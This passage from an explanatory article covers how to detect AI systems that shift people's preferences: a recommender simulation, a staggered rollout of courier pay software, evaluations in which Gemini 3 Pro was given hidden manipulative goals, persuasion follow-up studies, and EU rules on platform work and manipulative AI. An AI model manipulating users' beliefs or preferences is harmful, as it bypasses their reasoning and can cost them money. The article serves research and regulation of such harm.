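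In those tests, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on its model of users, so the researchers tried that too. The sums were then 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The model estimated the first sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem. It would still have chosen the better recommender, because the model ranked the two correctly.

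The simulation can't show how often real recommenders change people like this. The researchers deliberately designed it so that a recommender could do better by shifting preferences, and they could check the model's estimates only because they had programmed the users' true preferences. With real people, a company could check only whether the model predicted their choices. The formula also treats choices as the result of preferences and what the app offers. If a courier started taking £4 jobs because the café had closed, the model could wrongly infer a new preference from her lack of alternatives.

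### A rollout in three waves

Researchers can measure a system's actual effect only after real people have used it. The 40-town experiment compared towns that had the software with towns still waiting for it, and a rollout in several waves allows more than one such comparison. Suppose a delivery firm introduces pay software in 30 towns, ten at a time, in an order chosen by lottery. Just before each new wave starts, outside researchers ask the same couriers for the lowest fee they would accept for a standard job.

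| Towns | January | July | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (software from January) | £5.20 | £4.70 | £4.40 |
| Wave 2 (software from July) | £5.00 | £4.90 | £4.40 |
| Wave 3 (software from next January) | £4.90 | £4.80 | £4.70 |

Between January and July, the average minimum fell by 50p in the first wave and by 10p in the towns still waiting. The estimated effect of six months with the software is therefore a fall of 40p (50p − 10p). Comparing only the July figures would be misleading, because couriers in the first wave happened to start with higher minimums.

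The second wave provides another estimate. Its average fell by 50p between July and the next January, while the third wave's fell by 10p, so the effect is again 40p. Over the full year, the first wave's average fell by 80p and the third's by 20p, so the estimated effect of a year's exposure is 60p.

The first wave is not a valid comparison for the second, because its couriers were still adjusting to the software and their minimums don't show what would have happened without it. Those minimums fell by another 30p in the second half of the year, so comparing the two waves would make the effect on the second seem to be only 20p.

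The researchers should also check whether the 40p effect could be due to chance. They could randomly relabel the towns thousands of times and count how often ten towns chosen this way show an effect at least as large. Even a clear result would show only that the software had lowered couriers' minimums. It might have done so by teaching them which jobs are quick, and few people would call that manipulation.

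### Couriers who leave and towns that affect each other

If the researchers surveyed whoever was working on each date, minimums could seem to fall just because the choosiest couriers had quit. Following the same people avoids this error, but some will stop answering. If those who adjusted most easily are also the most likely to stay, their answers will exaggerate the effect. Researchers can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result, which statisticians call bounding. Suppose 80 of 100 couriers in the first wave answer in July, and their minimums have fallen by an average of 50p. If the other 20 had lowered theirs by £1 each, the average fall would be 60p, while if they had raised theirs by 50p, it would be 30p. Subtracting the 10p fall in the waiting towns, and assuming everyone there answered, gives an effect of between 20p and 50p. The range depends on how extreme the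 missing answers could plausibly be.

Spillovers, where the software affects towns that don't have it yet, can bias the estimate in either direction. Couriers in a waiting town may hear from friends that £4 is now normal and lower their own minimums. The waiting towns would then look too similar to the towns with the software, and the estimate would be too small. A rival firm might instead raise its fees in the waiting towns to win over couriers before the software arrives. That would raise minimums there and make the estimate too large.

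The researchers could look for spillovers by comparing waiting towns at different distances from the first wave. Say minimums fell by 15p in nearby towns and 5p in distant ones. Using only the distant towns for comparison would raise the six-month estimate from 40p to 45p. Comparing by distance wouldn't help if couriers across the country talked in the same online groups.

### Four other tests

Most firms won't run a lottery, so researchers may have to rely on other evidence. Each of the following tests can suggest manipulation where there was none or miss real manipulation.

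| Test | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the courier's preferences with those she recorded before joining | She accepts £4 because she has learned which jobs are quick | Rising rents would have led her to ask for £6, but the app has kept her at £5 |
| Withdraw the system | She becomes choosier because the human dispatcher who replaces it has better jobs to offer | Her new preferences last, so she carries on as before |
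| Tell her how the system influenced her | She refuses £4 jobs out of anger, although the app never changed her minimum | She doesn't mind, because the app has changed her standards too |
| Inspect what the system's score rewards | The score rewards changing couriers, but the software never learned how | The score looks harmless, but the firm keeps whichever version wins most acceptances over six months |

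Recording people's preferences in advance takes little effort, and it can't be done afterwards because people misremember what they used to want. The withdrawal test is worst at detecting the most lasting changes. A narrower version would produce fewer false positives. Instead of replacing the whole app, the firm could share out the £6 jobs by lottery and keep everything else the same.

Telling people what happened is the most direct way to test whether secrecy mattered. Researchers could tell some couriers about the withheld jobs and others something equally annoying but irrelevant, such as the chief executive's bonus, to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the anger it causes. If only the first group went back to refusing £4 jobs, and kept refusing them for months, their acceptance had probably depended on not knowing about the withheld jobs.

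Of these tests, only inspecting the score can work before anyone uses the system. But it can miss behaviour that no score rewarded. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating its training text, which includes novels with manipulative characters.

The tests are more convincing together. Suppose the software's score rewards acceptances, minimums fell by 40p in the rollout, and couriers who learned about the withheld jobs went back to asking for £5. Each result has an innocent explanation, but it would be hard to find one that fits all three.

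### What evaluations of chatbots measure

Researchers have tested manipulation by chatbots more directly than manipulation by management software. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. By this definition, manipulation always does some harm, even if the person loses nothing else.

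Participants rated their views on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model and rated their views again. They could then act on their views, including with money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't tell it to manipulate people, and they told it not to deceive them. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

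The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often didn't consistently make it more successful. A company that only counted such techniques in chat records could therefore flag a chatbot that sways nobody and miss one that sways many people.

These studies measured effects straight after the conversation, but research on persuasion has followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with chatbots, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their views remained a month later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements were still different about two weeks after short conversations, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

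*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up, surveying 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's advantage over humans remained when the researchers used bounding to account for people who dropped out.

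Most of these follow-ups measured agreement with statements or moral judgements, which can change because someone has heard a good argument. They don't show whether people would choose differently given the same options and information. One part of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* comes closer by measuring real donations. The AI initially raised more than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

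The 28-day ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues did measure a preference, whom people would choose to confide in. But it didn't test for manipulation, and it compared preferences only before and after the month of chats. None of these studies shows that a chatbot manipulated people into a lasting change in what they want.

### What workers can find out for themselves

Drivers and couriers can obtain some of the evidence without the firm's cooperation. The drivers in the study by Binns and colleagues got their records from Uber through data requests, which people in the EU also have a right to make. Uber typically sent each driver 40 to 45 files, many from its internal systems.

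The files showed what passengers paid for each trip, which Uber doesn't show drivers and bars them from asking about. With both the fare and the driver's pay, the researchers could work out Uber's share of each trip. Pooling the records of 258 drivers gave them a much better idea of how the system treated drivers in general than one driver's records could have.

Data requests are a limited way to detect manipulation. Companies decide what to record and how to organise it, and they don't have to provide data they never collected. Trip records can show that pay fell or offers changed, but not what drivers wanted beforehand or whether changing their preferences improved the software's results.

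Drivers could fill part of this gap by surveying one another. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023, a few months before the rest of the country. If drivers in London and other cities had recorded the lowest fares they would accept, once that January and again in the spring, they would have had a small study of a staggered rollout. It would have been weaker evidence than a lottery, because anything else that changed in London that spring could also have explained a difference between the cities.

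### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) would give workers much more information. It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters behind automated decisions and their relative importance, including how a worker's own behaviour affects the decisions. If a courier's past acceptances were an important factor in how the software set her pay, the platform would have to tell her.

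Platforms must give workers this information by their first working day and before any change that affects working conditions. They must also let workers transfer their data to someone else free of charge, which would make studies like the Uber one easier. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and have a human review it.

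The Directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to predict whether she will exercise rights such as joining a collective action. These rules cover self-employed couriers too. A separate ban on systems that put "undue pressure" on workers covers only those who count as employees. The Directive doesn't require platforms to measure whether workers' preferences have changed, and it doesn't expressly require them to disclose what their pay software is trained to maximise.

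EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

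The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions, all of which a case has to meet:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
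- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Of the four features, the ban requires harm but not intent. A company can break it without meaning to manipulate anyone, unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The influence doesn't always have to be covert either, because the ban can cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. However, Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists AI companions designed to increase engagement among the systems unlikely to cause significant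 harm, provided they involve no manipulative or deceptive practices. A chatbot that people wanted more and more while enjoying it less would therefore not automatically be illegal.

The delivery software would be a difficult case. If a courier does 20 jobs a week for £4 that she would otherwise have done for £5, she loses about £1,000 a year. The guidelines cover financial harm and cumulative effects, so this loss might be significant enough. A second ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, could also apply if the software took advantage of her poverty. But under either ban, a regulator would have to show that the software had distorted her decisions, which would require knowing what she would have accepted without it. The Platform Work Directive could help, because advance notice of a change gives unions a chance to record beforehand what couriers will accept. The directive doesn't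 say how much notice is required.
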